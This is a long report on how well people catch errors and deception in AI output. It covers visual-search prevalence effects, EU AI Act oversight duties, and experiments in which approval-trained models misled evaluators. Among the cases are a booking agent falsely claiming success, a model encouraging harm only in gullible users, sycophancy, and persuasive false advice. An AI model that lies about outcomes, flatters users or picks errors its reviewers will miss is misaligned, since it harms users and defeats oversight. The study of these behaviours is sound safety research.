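As an AI improves, its mediator sees fewer mistakes, which may make her worse at catching those that remain. The evidence comes from *visual search*, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*.

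Researchers have replicated the low-prevalence effect many times. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists radiologists, airport screeners and drivers among the people who show it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that people sometimes get used to answering "no target" and do so too quickly. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) blame lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

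Even with the prevalence effect, fewer errors get past a mediator when the AI is more accurate. Suppose she checks 1,000 answers and misses errors at the rates in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment. If 500 answers are wrong, she misses 35 errors. If only ten are wrong, she misses three, but she now catches 70% of the errors instead of 93%. That lower catch rate would help a system that answers honestly nearly all the time and misleads its reader only when the stakes are high.

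These experiments did not involve people checking an AI, and reading a legal argument differs from scanning a picture of a suitcase. But if the effect carries over to checking AI output, experiments with frequent errors will tend to overstate the share of errors people would catch in ordinary use. The table shows how common errors were in the main studies.

| Study | Participants | Share of AI output that was wrong | Origin of the errors |
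|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues, first trial | 44 doctors | 3 of 6 cases, for half the doctors | Planted |
| Qazi and colleagues, trial of warnings | 72 doctors | 3 of 6 cases | Planted |
| Kaufman and Murali | 86 programmers | About half | Language models' own mistakes |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of the last 40 mammograms | Planted in a simulated AI |
| Xu and colleagues, lay study | 623 lay people | 2 of 12 photographs | The AI's own mistakes |
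| Chanda and colleagues | 46 dermatology doctors | About 1 in 8 answers | The AI's own mistakes |

A company whose AI writes 1,000 routine letters might find only a handful of serious mistakes. But its staff may have more time than the participants in an experiment, and more to lose if they approve a bad letter.

The prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including pairing up searchers and forcing them to slow down. The only one that worked was mixing in short bursts of images with frequent targets and telling people whether their answers were right. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. An organisation could try the same with AI output by occasionally giving its mediators a batch full of known errors. However, *Comparing Breast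 Screening Protocols* found that slipping test images into a series of mammograms worked no better than having two people read each one.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will soon require human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand what it can and cannot do, detect malfunctions and unexpected behaviour, and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, stop the system, and remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias.

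These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* listed human oversight among the requirements that a proposed amendment would postpone. The final amendment took effect in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 as the start date for systems under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety laws. A chatbot that answers a tenant's question about her lease would not normally count as high-risk.

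Awareness of automation bias is unlikely to be enough. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' first trial had spent 20 hours learning about language models, including how to evaluate their output critically, but flawed advice still lowered their scores. A doctor who knows she tends to trust a machine too much still doesn't know which of its six recommendations is wrong. The coloured lights in the second trial at least suggested where to look.

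Article 14 does not explicitly mention a system that chooses its answers to mislead its overseer. Such behaviour would count as unexpected, so an overseer who discovered it would have the power to intervene. But the article treats overreliance as a tendency of the person and doesn't address a system that exploits it. The article also generally requires two people to verify separately any match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, before anyone acts on it. The second person helps less against an error that exploits a weakness both people share.

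### Errors that do not adapt to the reader

In all of these experiments, the wrong answers were determined before the participants saw them. Qazi and colleagues planted clinically significant errors, but they did not track which ones a doctor caught and then write errors she was more likely to miss. Kaufman and Murali's faulty assertions came from models that had no information about the programmers who would read them. Training on human ratings may have left the models with some mistakes that people tend to approve, but none of the models learned from the participants' decisions during the experiment.

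These results suggest how much an AI could gain by choosing which errors to make. Kaufman and Murali's programmers caught the faulty assertion for one function 75% of the time, but only 10% of the time for a function that compared two lists. An AI that could choose between these errors would raise its chance of approval from 25% to 90% by making the second. Only a dozen or so people judged each assertion, and these are extreme examples, so the true gap is probably smaller. An AI might also choose wrong answers that a source it can cite seems to support, or give ten correct answers before trying a false one.

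To test this, researchers would need to let an answerer see which errors a mediator had caught before choosing its next error. The coloured-light warnings would need the same test. The three models behind the lights rated errors that the experimenters had planted to mislead doctors, but an answerer that knew about the lights would have a reason to look for errors that those models would also accept.

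## Experiments on answers trained to win approval

The experiments on honest errors never used participants' verdicts to train the AI that had made the mistakes. Developers of commercial language models do train them on people's ratings, and several research teams have tested whether this makes wrong answers harder to catch. The best-known experiment found that it does, but a later re-examination cast doubt on part of its evidence.

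### How approval becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers call the model that predicts people's ratings a *reward model*. It usually learns from comparisons between two answers to the same question, and gives each answer a score *r*. Under a common formula, the chance that people prefer answer *a* to answer *b* is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>a</sub> − *r*<sub>b</sub>)</sup>), so an answer that scores one point higher than another has about a 73% chance of being preferred. Developers then train the language model to give answers that score highly, and add a penalty to keep it from drifting too far from where it started.

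Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how far this can shift a model's behaviour. If training works perfectly, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e<sup>β*r*</sup>, where β measures how hard the developers push for reward. Suppose the tenant writes that she thinks one month's notice is enough, when her lease requires two. Before training, the model agrees with her in 30% of its answers and corrects her in the other 70%. If the reward model scores agreement one point higher and β is 1, the share of answers that agree rises to

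0.3e / (0.3e + 0.7) ≈ 54%.

With β at 2, agreement rises to 76%. If the reward model scored correction one point higher instead, training with β at 1 would cut agreement from 30% to 14%. When the reward model favors agreement, training with β at 1 would raise the share of answers that agree with her from 1% to only about 3%, so the danger is greatest when the model's answers are already mixed.

A system with no aims at all would change in the same way.

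### Wrong answers before and after training

Wen and colleagues tested the effect on people with two kinds of task. In one, a small language model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, a small coding model wrote a program to solve a problem. The team trained each model to win approval, then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training without telling them which was which.

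The team hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers to the questions, and gave them three minutes per answer. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take most people more than ten minutes to read, so the evaluators had to search for the relevant part. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run the code on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, and the team had already dropped candidates who were careless or agreed with everything.

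The models were trained with rewards from different sources. One learned from a reward model that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments. Another learned from general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two AIs. No large set of human verdicts on programs was available, so the team rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. The correlation between this reward and the students' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation of 0.63 among the students themselves.

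| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

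The models' accuracy hardly improved, so most of the extra approval went to wrong answers. In the worst case, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of answers, which is worse than random guessing. To compare false approval fairly, the team counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

The evaluators seemed to try at least as hard when judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes on questions in both cases. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the readers in the two question experiments and for nine of the ten students, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

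### What made the wrong answers pass

Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version did it more convincingly. For a question about open-access journals, it supplied economic statistics and attributed them to named researchers, and the evaluator cited those statistics in agreeing with its answer. Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, and readers noticed. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their logical mistakes were subtler.

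Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test a student wrote, while the trained model produced wrong programs that passed all three to five of a student's tests. In one pair, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but the student approved the worse program because it passed every test they tried.

The trained model's programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions, the short named pieces that let a reader check one step at a time, and more tangled loops and conditions. The students had to rely more on their tests, the part of their checking that the reward had imitated. They also tended to look for crashes caused by reading past the end of a list, and the trained model made that mistake less often. Its remaining errors were where the students seldom looked.

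For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models with rewards for actual correctness and had people judge 160 of the questions. Accuracy improved, and false approval rose far less than after training for approval. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the harm.

They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had found such a detector almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model they had trained to sabotage code when a trigger appeared. On the model trained for approval, it did little better than guessing. A developer who tests a detector only on sabotage could easily overestimate how well it will find mistakes from a model trained for approval.

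### The missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR 2026 blog-track post, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that this was ordinary training. When they reran the experiment's code, their trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

The code cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to settle the question. It answered no for about 86 to 88% of the shortened stories. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, with no part of the story, so it could not distinguish a real quotation from an invented one.

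A model in this position usually cannot find the right answer and gains nothing from finding it, but it can still make its argument sound better. Chandna and colleagues regard both problems as serious bugs that any developer would want to fix. The original paper mentions neither.

They then repeated the experiment with questions and Chatbot Arena preferences. They gave the full story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment.

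To find out how much the missing text mattered, they cut the text again and kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but even with the text missing, the newer model did not show what they call reward hacking, in which the reward rises while accuracy falls. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the missing text entirely explains the reward hacking in the original experiment. The reward still rose while accuracy barely moved, however, and Wen and colleagues had set out to study a gap between approval and correctness.

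The original team replied that the limits were part of the design. It said that human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either, and that people with little time cannot check a long article for every answer they rate. It also argued that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts, so cutting the texts is common. The team still described the result as unintended, but accepted that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

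Chandna and colleagues answer that the judges in the earlier research had other help in telling whether an argument was right. A rater who searches a story for three minutes also differs from a reward model that never receives the story, because the rater will catch some invented quotations and training will then discourage them.

### What survives the re-examination

The results from the human evaluators still stand, because the evaluators did see the whole passage. They approved more wrong answers from the trained models, and nobody has rerun that part of the study. The re-examination does weaken the claim that normal training would produce answers like these. On the question task, the experiment shows what can happen when the reward depends on how an argument sounds and the model has little chance of being right.

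The rerun measured accuracy but not how convincing the remaining errors were. A model that answers 72% of questions correctly might still give very persuasive wrong answers to the other 28%. If its false approval rate had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original study, people would have approved wrong answers to about 20% of all questions after training, compared with 24% before. They would have been better off overall, even though each wrong answer was harder to catch. Only another study with human evaluators could show whether this happened.

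The programming result has lost less credibility. The code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that students found hard to read. But most descriptions were complete, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat this training. A model rewarded for passing simple tests should get better at passing them. The more useful finding is that the students' own tests, which the model had never seen, were similar enough to the training tests for its wrong programs to pass them too. With only ten students, the rise in their error rates was barely significant (*p* = 0.049), so its size is uncertain.

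Chandna and colleagues do not deny that rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. They accept that this has happened in commercial products, but attribute it to feedback from users. The experiment was meant to represent feedback from *annotators*, whom a developer pays to judge answers, usually to other people's questions. Users, by contrast, rate answers to their own questions, often before they know whether the answers were any good.

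### Users who can't see what happened

Before he took part in the re-examination, Carroll co-wrote *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), for which the team trained a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users, so the experiment shows what behavior this kind of training can produce, but not how often real people would reward that behavior.

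In one scenario, a user asks the AI to book a ticket and the booking system returns an error that only the AI can see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the AI reported the error. After training, the AI often claimed that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. Users gave their ratings during the conversation, before they would have discovered at the airport that they had no ticket.

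Another scenario involved people who wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use. Williams and colleagues first had every simulated user reward this encouragement. They then had only a small minority reward it, and gave those users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from these cues and encourage only them, while still giving most other users sensible advice.

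This complicates the distinction between unintended sophistry and strategic answers. A model that had only learned to write persuasively would answer every reader the same way, but this one changed its answers depending on the reader, without being instructed to and with its weights already fixed. An expert who tests such a model before release may get excellent answers because she doesn't sound gullible. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

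The team tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped more, though in some cases the trained model learned subtler manipulation that the filter did not catch.

### Shopping advice and simulated customers

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report some of the largest effects. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth. They studied a shopping assistant that can see a table of product features while the customer sees little more than the price. The customer asks for a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and the assistant can say that the cheapest product has it, lacks it, or may or may not have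 it.

When the table showed that the product lacked the feature, the assistant claimed that the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training for customer satisfaction and in 67.9% afterwards. When the table gave no information about the feature, the share of such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

People played a smaller part in this study than "human feedback" suggests. The trained models came from *RLHS*, an earlier paper by the same team (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and supplied the ratings. In *Machine Bullshit*, a language model also classified the assistant's claims. Two groups of people, of 1,200 and 300, were used to check how well an AI judge recognised evasive or misleading language. The judge matched the majority's verdict 70 to 90% of the time, but the people agreed with one another very little. The figures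 therefore show that an assistant learned to mislead a simulated customer, but not how many human shoppers would have believed it.

Training had mainly made what the assistant told people depend less on the information it had. It did not seem to have confused the assistant about the products. When the researchers gave it multiple-choice questions and measured the probability it assigned to each option, those probabilities had changed much less than its claims to customers.

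Paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, also became more common and more harmful. The researchers scored each purchase from −1, for a product without the feature the customer wanted, to 1, for the cheapest product that had it. Paltering was associated with a score 0.49 lower before training and 0.89 lower after it.

*RLHS* proposes to remedy this by collecting the rating after the customer has found out what she bought. A language model simulates the outcome, and the evaluator sees it before giving a score, so the assistant gains nothing from raising false hopes. When evaluators rated the conversation immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the value of the purchases fell below zero. When they saw the simulated outcome first, both satisfaction and value rose. In a separate online study with human participants, the assistant trained on these later ratings left people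 better off and more satisfied than the one trained on immediate ratings.

The remedy works only if the harm appears in the outcome the evaluator sees. A tenant who gave too little notice will find out when her landlord asks for another month's rent. But a programmer whose script secretly copied his customer database might still give the script the top rating a year later.

### When raters reward agreement

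*Sycophancy*, in which a model endorses a false belief the user seems to hold, is the most thoroughly studied way to win approval without being right. To see how often rewards encourage it, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to a previous answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models.

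The reward models gave the agreeing responses the higher average score for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Corrections scored higher for most prompts, but not nearly often enough for a user with a mistaken belief to rely on being corrected.

They then had a language model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. With more responses to choose from, the model agreed with users' mistakes more often on prompts where the average reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. For example, if 30% of responses agree with the user and those always score higher, the best of four will agree 76% of the time (1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>), compared with less than 1% (0.3<sup>4</sup>) if the corrections always score higher.

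Whether the reward favours agreement depends on how strongly raters prefer it as well as how often, so a few cases in which raters emphatically reject flattery can outweigh many in which they mildly like it. For example, 60% of raters might prefer the agreeing answer to a correction in nine out of ten comparisons, and only 1% in the tenth, perhaps because the flattery is absurd. Raters would then choose agreement 54% of the time overall. But the usual formula for learning rewards uses the logarithm of the odds, which is about 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth. The average is slightly negative, so the learned reward would favour correction.

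Raters may like agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, since that person is most likely to hold the false belief. They did not test this conjecture, which would fit the distinction between users and annotators.

They also derive a correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the tenant example, a penalty of one point would bring agreement back down from 54% to 30%. To apply the correction, developers need to know which beliefs are false and to recognise agreement reliably, including agreement by emphasis or omission. If their detector makes mistakes, a model trained against it may learn to exploit them.

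Xu (2025) adds in *The Policy Cliff* that the change can be sudden. Suppose a truthful answer deserves a reward of 0.80 and a persuasive false one 0.79. A system that always gives the highest-scoring answer will choose the truthful one, but if raters overvalue the false answer by only 0.02, it will choose the false one every time. Training that keeps the answers varied makes the change more gradual, but the system will then sometimes give a worse answer. Xu presents Wen and colleagues' experiment as a case in which truthful answers gave way to persuasive ones. This goes further than their data, in which accuracy stayed about the same and the wrong answers became more convincing.

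### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into the problem in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made the model markedly more eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

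Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI published no data with these early explanations of its own update. It had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, so outsiders can't tell how much of the shift the ratings caused.

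According to the account, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though none explicitly identified flattery as the problem. The model generally did well on automated tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and these results, and it released the update.

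The trial with users was a poor check for this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the company had just added to the training. A model that had learned to win those ratings was likely to do well in the trial. The testers, who knew how the model was supposed to behave, instead judged whether its answers seemed right to them.

Within two days of the release, OpenAI concluded from its monitoring, including feedback from users, that something was wrong. Enough people could evidently recognise the flattery once it was widespread, even if they had not marked it down in individual conversations. OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release process and let testers' concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when trial results looked good.

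## Experiments with advisers that argue for an assigned or false answer

Nobody told the models in the approval experiments to mislead people, but in other experiments researchers assign an AI or a person an answer to argue for, sometimes a false one, and count how many people the adviser persuades. Although the experimenter sets the aim, the adviser picks its words for their effect on the listener, so these experiments come closer than the others to testing people against strategic answers.

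### Persuasion on political questions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, reports four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed the proposal by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

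The researchers tried to find strong human opponents. They held a tournament with 1,154 entrants to pick the best amateurs, and recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. In each group, the most persuasive person won £1,000.

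| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments, and none of the estimates exceeded the AI's average.

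In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with the control group, a conversation with the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and a conversation with a canvasser increased it by about 7 pence.

Most of the change in people's opinions faded. When the team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The extra willingness to donate had also disappeared. A waiting period before an irreversible decision might therefore weaken an AI's influence, but the study does not show how much of the effect fades in the first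 few days.

### Slowing the AI down

The AI replied in less than a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The researchers tried to narrow the gap by giving 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This raised their effect by only 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), so it may not have helped at all.

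When the researchers also made the AI write at about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The likely reason is that the slower AI made fewer claims. The number of checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted how many minds changed better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

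Limiting the AI to about 50 words per message and slowing its replies removed much of the advantage it got from writing more, which is a practical reason to limit how much an AI can write to its mediator. These limits did not make the AI harmless, since it still persuaded people as well as coached champions did.

### A quiz with true and false advice

Policy proposals have no agreed right answer, so the political experiments cannot show how often people accept a wrong one. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used a quiz instead in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. The 888 quiz takers each answered ten two-option questions on trivia, optical illusions and forecasts. Some worked alone, and the others chatted about each question with either a human persuader or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On each question, the persuader had to argue for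 a randomly assigned answer, which could be right or wrong.

The team paid quiz takers for correct answers and human persuaders for successful persuasion. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that the advice might not help.

| Advice | Correct answers | Compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | – |
| Claude argued for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
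| A person argued for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
| Claude argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 points |
| A person argued for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 points |

Claude's false advice did slightly more harm than its true advice did good, but people who worked alone already got most questions right, so they had more correct answers to lose than errors to fix. True advice removed about 41% of the errors people made alone (12.2 of 29.8 points), while false advice removed about 22% of their correct answers (15.1 of 70.2). By this measure, quiz takers were more open to correction than to deception, although not nearly enough to make the adviser safe. If both effects stayed the same size, Claude's advice would improve people's scores only if it argued for the right answer more than about 55% of the time.

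Quiz takers' agreement with Claude's false advice fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while their agreement with its true advice did not fall significantly. Those who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one became more sceptical, following its advice on 60.5% of later questions instead of 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference.

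In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues used another model, DeepSeek v3, and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. The model's true advice raised accuracy by 8.3 points, and its false advice lowered accuracy by 17.5 points.

The researchers suspected that Claude persuaded people partly by sounding certain, because it used more words such as "completely" and "totally" than the human persuaders did. The political experiments did not support this explanation, since the AI used fewer such words than people did, and adjusting for them did not reduce its persuasive advantage.

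Participants in these studies had less at stake than people who review AI output in practice. Someone who changed his mind about a policy proposal lost nothing, and a quiz taker who answered wrongly lost part of a small bonus. Participants also had fewer ways to check what the adviser told them. Liu and colleagues banned web searches, whereas a tenant can read her lease and a programmer can run the code.

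### What people learn from an adviser's record

A mediator who cannot check an answer might judge it by the adviser's track record. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tests how well this works. Participants first answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability. After being warned that their adviser might not always be correct, they discussed five of their answers with it for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the adviser was usually GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie.

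The first four conversations gave the adviser a good or bad record, and the fifth tested what the participant had learned from it. In the third experiment, with 420 students, the fifth conversation was about the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The AI always argued for the wrong answer on that question, and the table shows how often it succeeded.

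| AI's first four answers | Participant saw the right answer after each conversation | Participant saw no answers |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, receiving four wrong answers did not clearly protect people from a fifth. The difference between 48% and 38% could have been due to chance. With feedback, people learned to distrust the bad adviser, and it succeeded much less often.

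But the highest figure in the table also comes from people who received feedback. The AI first gave them four correct answers, which the feedback confirmed, and then talked two-thirds of them out of a correct answer they had been almost sure of. This is a small version of the treacherous turn that Bostrom described, except that the experimenters decided when the AI turned. Feedback protects a mediator well from an adviser that is often wrong, but it may do harm when the adviser rarely lies, because each confirmed answer makes the eventual lie more believable.

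People also seem to trust an AI before it has any track record. In the first experiment, participants readily followed the AI's advice from the start and became more cautious only after seeing it make mistakes. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and human advisers, people sided with the AI in 83% of all conversations and with the human in 65%. Human advisers gained little from a good record. They won the last conversation 51% of the time after four right answers and 45% after a mixed record, while GPT-5 won 90% of the time after four right answers and 55% after a mixed record.

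Prior knowledge offers some protection against false answers. Across all four experiments, the AIs persuaded people of true answers more often than false ones, but only when people held their own view strongly. The gap was about 17 percentage points for participants who were 90% confident in their first answer, and about one point for those who were 50% confident. People usually ask an AI about things they are unsure of, so many of them would get little protection.

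Some falsehoods are also hard to defend. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its tenth-day size. The answer is day nine, but some AI advisers had to argue for day five, and they conceded in 54% of those conversations. Anyone can check the answer by counting back one day, and a persistent participant could make the AI's position look silly. On 11 of the 30 questions, the AI never conceded. GPT-5 did not concede in any of its 702 conversations, partly because the researchers had removed the two questions that produced the most concessions.

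### When the judge knows that the adviser may be lying

The participants in these studies knew that their adviser could be wrong. In *consultancy*, the judge also knows that the adviser, called the consultant, may have been assigned to defend the wrong answer. The consultant argues for one answer, and the judge asks questions and decides after a few rounds. Researchers usually compare this with debate, in which a second adviser argues for the other answer.

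If the consultant has an equal chance of receiving the right or the wrong answer, the judge's accuracy is

(*a* + 1 − *b*) / 2,

where *a* is the share of right answers she accepts and *b* is her false approval rate. A judge who accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones is correct 75% of the time. If the consultant is equally convincing on both sides, she is correct only half the time, however fluent and well informed its arguments are. On the quiz, which differs from consultancy mainly in how clearly people understood the adviser's role, the same calculation gives 69% for people advised by Claude, about a point below those who worked alone.

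Early experiments with human judges used questions about a long text that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Researchers hoped each side would point to passages that exposed the other's mistakes. In the first attempts, in 2022, people wrote debates of one or two turns, which did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues tried longer exchanges between skilled human debaters, and their judges did better than judges who heard from a single consultant. Debates between copies of GPT-4 did not bring the same benefit. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and that choosing more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate.

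That last result matters because a more persuasive consultant is a danger to a judge who has no other help, while in a debate greater skill also helps the side that is right. However, the experiments that worked best gave debaters a text that the judge could not see. A programmer who reviews an AI's code can see all of it but has difficulty following it. A 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, which used AI judges, found more mixed results when the debaters had no extra information.

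### Debates with an AI as the judge

Most of the newer experiments replace the human judge with a weaker AI, which can judge thousands of debates quickly. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, asked whether a critic would stop a model from learning to fool its judge. They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on difficult mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge:

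1. The model, as Alice, writes a solution.
2. A second copy, as Bob, writes a short critique of it. Bob is trained along with Alice.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. It votes eight times.
4. Alice's main reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. With six votes out of eight, Alice earns 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

For comparison, the team trained a model without Bob, the critic. The judge gave it rising scores while its answers became less accurate, much as training on human ratings can reward whatever people approve of, right or wrong. With Bob, the judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and Alice kept most of her gains in accuracy. At its best, the model trained with a critic solved 74.7% of new problems, compared with 72.6% for the model trained without one. Training on the true answers would have given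 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

Peak accuracy improved by only two points. Accuracy also stayed near the peak for longer, which matters more because a developer who doesn't know the true answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

In early trials without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting him to 150 words, which also prevented him from explaining complicated mistakes properly. They think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

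Saying more helped an AI persuade both a weaker AI and the people in the political experiments, and a word limit reduced the advantage in both cases. That is some reason to expect that human judges need a limit too. But Kenton and colleagues had no human judges, and an AI judge's weaknesses may differ from a person's. We can learn more from their results about how to train a model than about how well a person at a checkpoint would resist it.

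The order of speaking can also sway an AI judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four language models debated moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. When they spoke in turn, the judge significantly favoured the second speaker, who could answer an argument without facing a reply. The questions had no right answers, so the experiment did not measure accuracy. But an organisation that relied on debate would need to balance the speaking order, because a bad argument might otherwise win by coming last.

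### A friendly or hostile chess adviser

Chess offers a way to test advisers that are much more skilled than the person they advise. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed giving a player an AI oracle designed either to help her win or to make her lose. She knows the odds of each but not which kind she has. They described how such oracles could be trained but did not build them or report any games.

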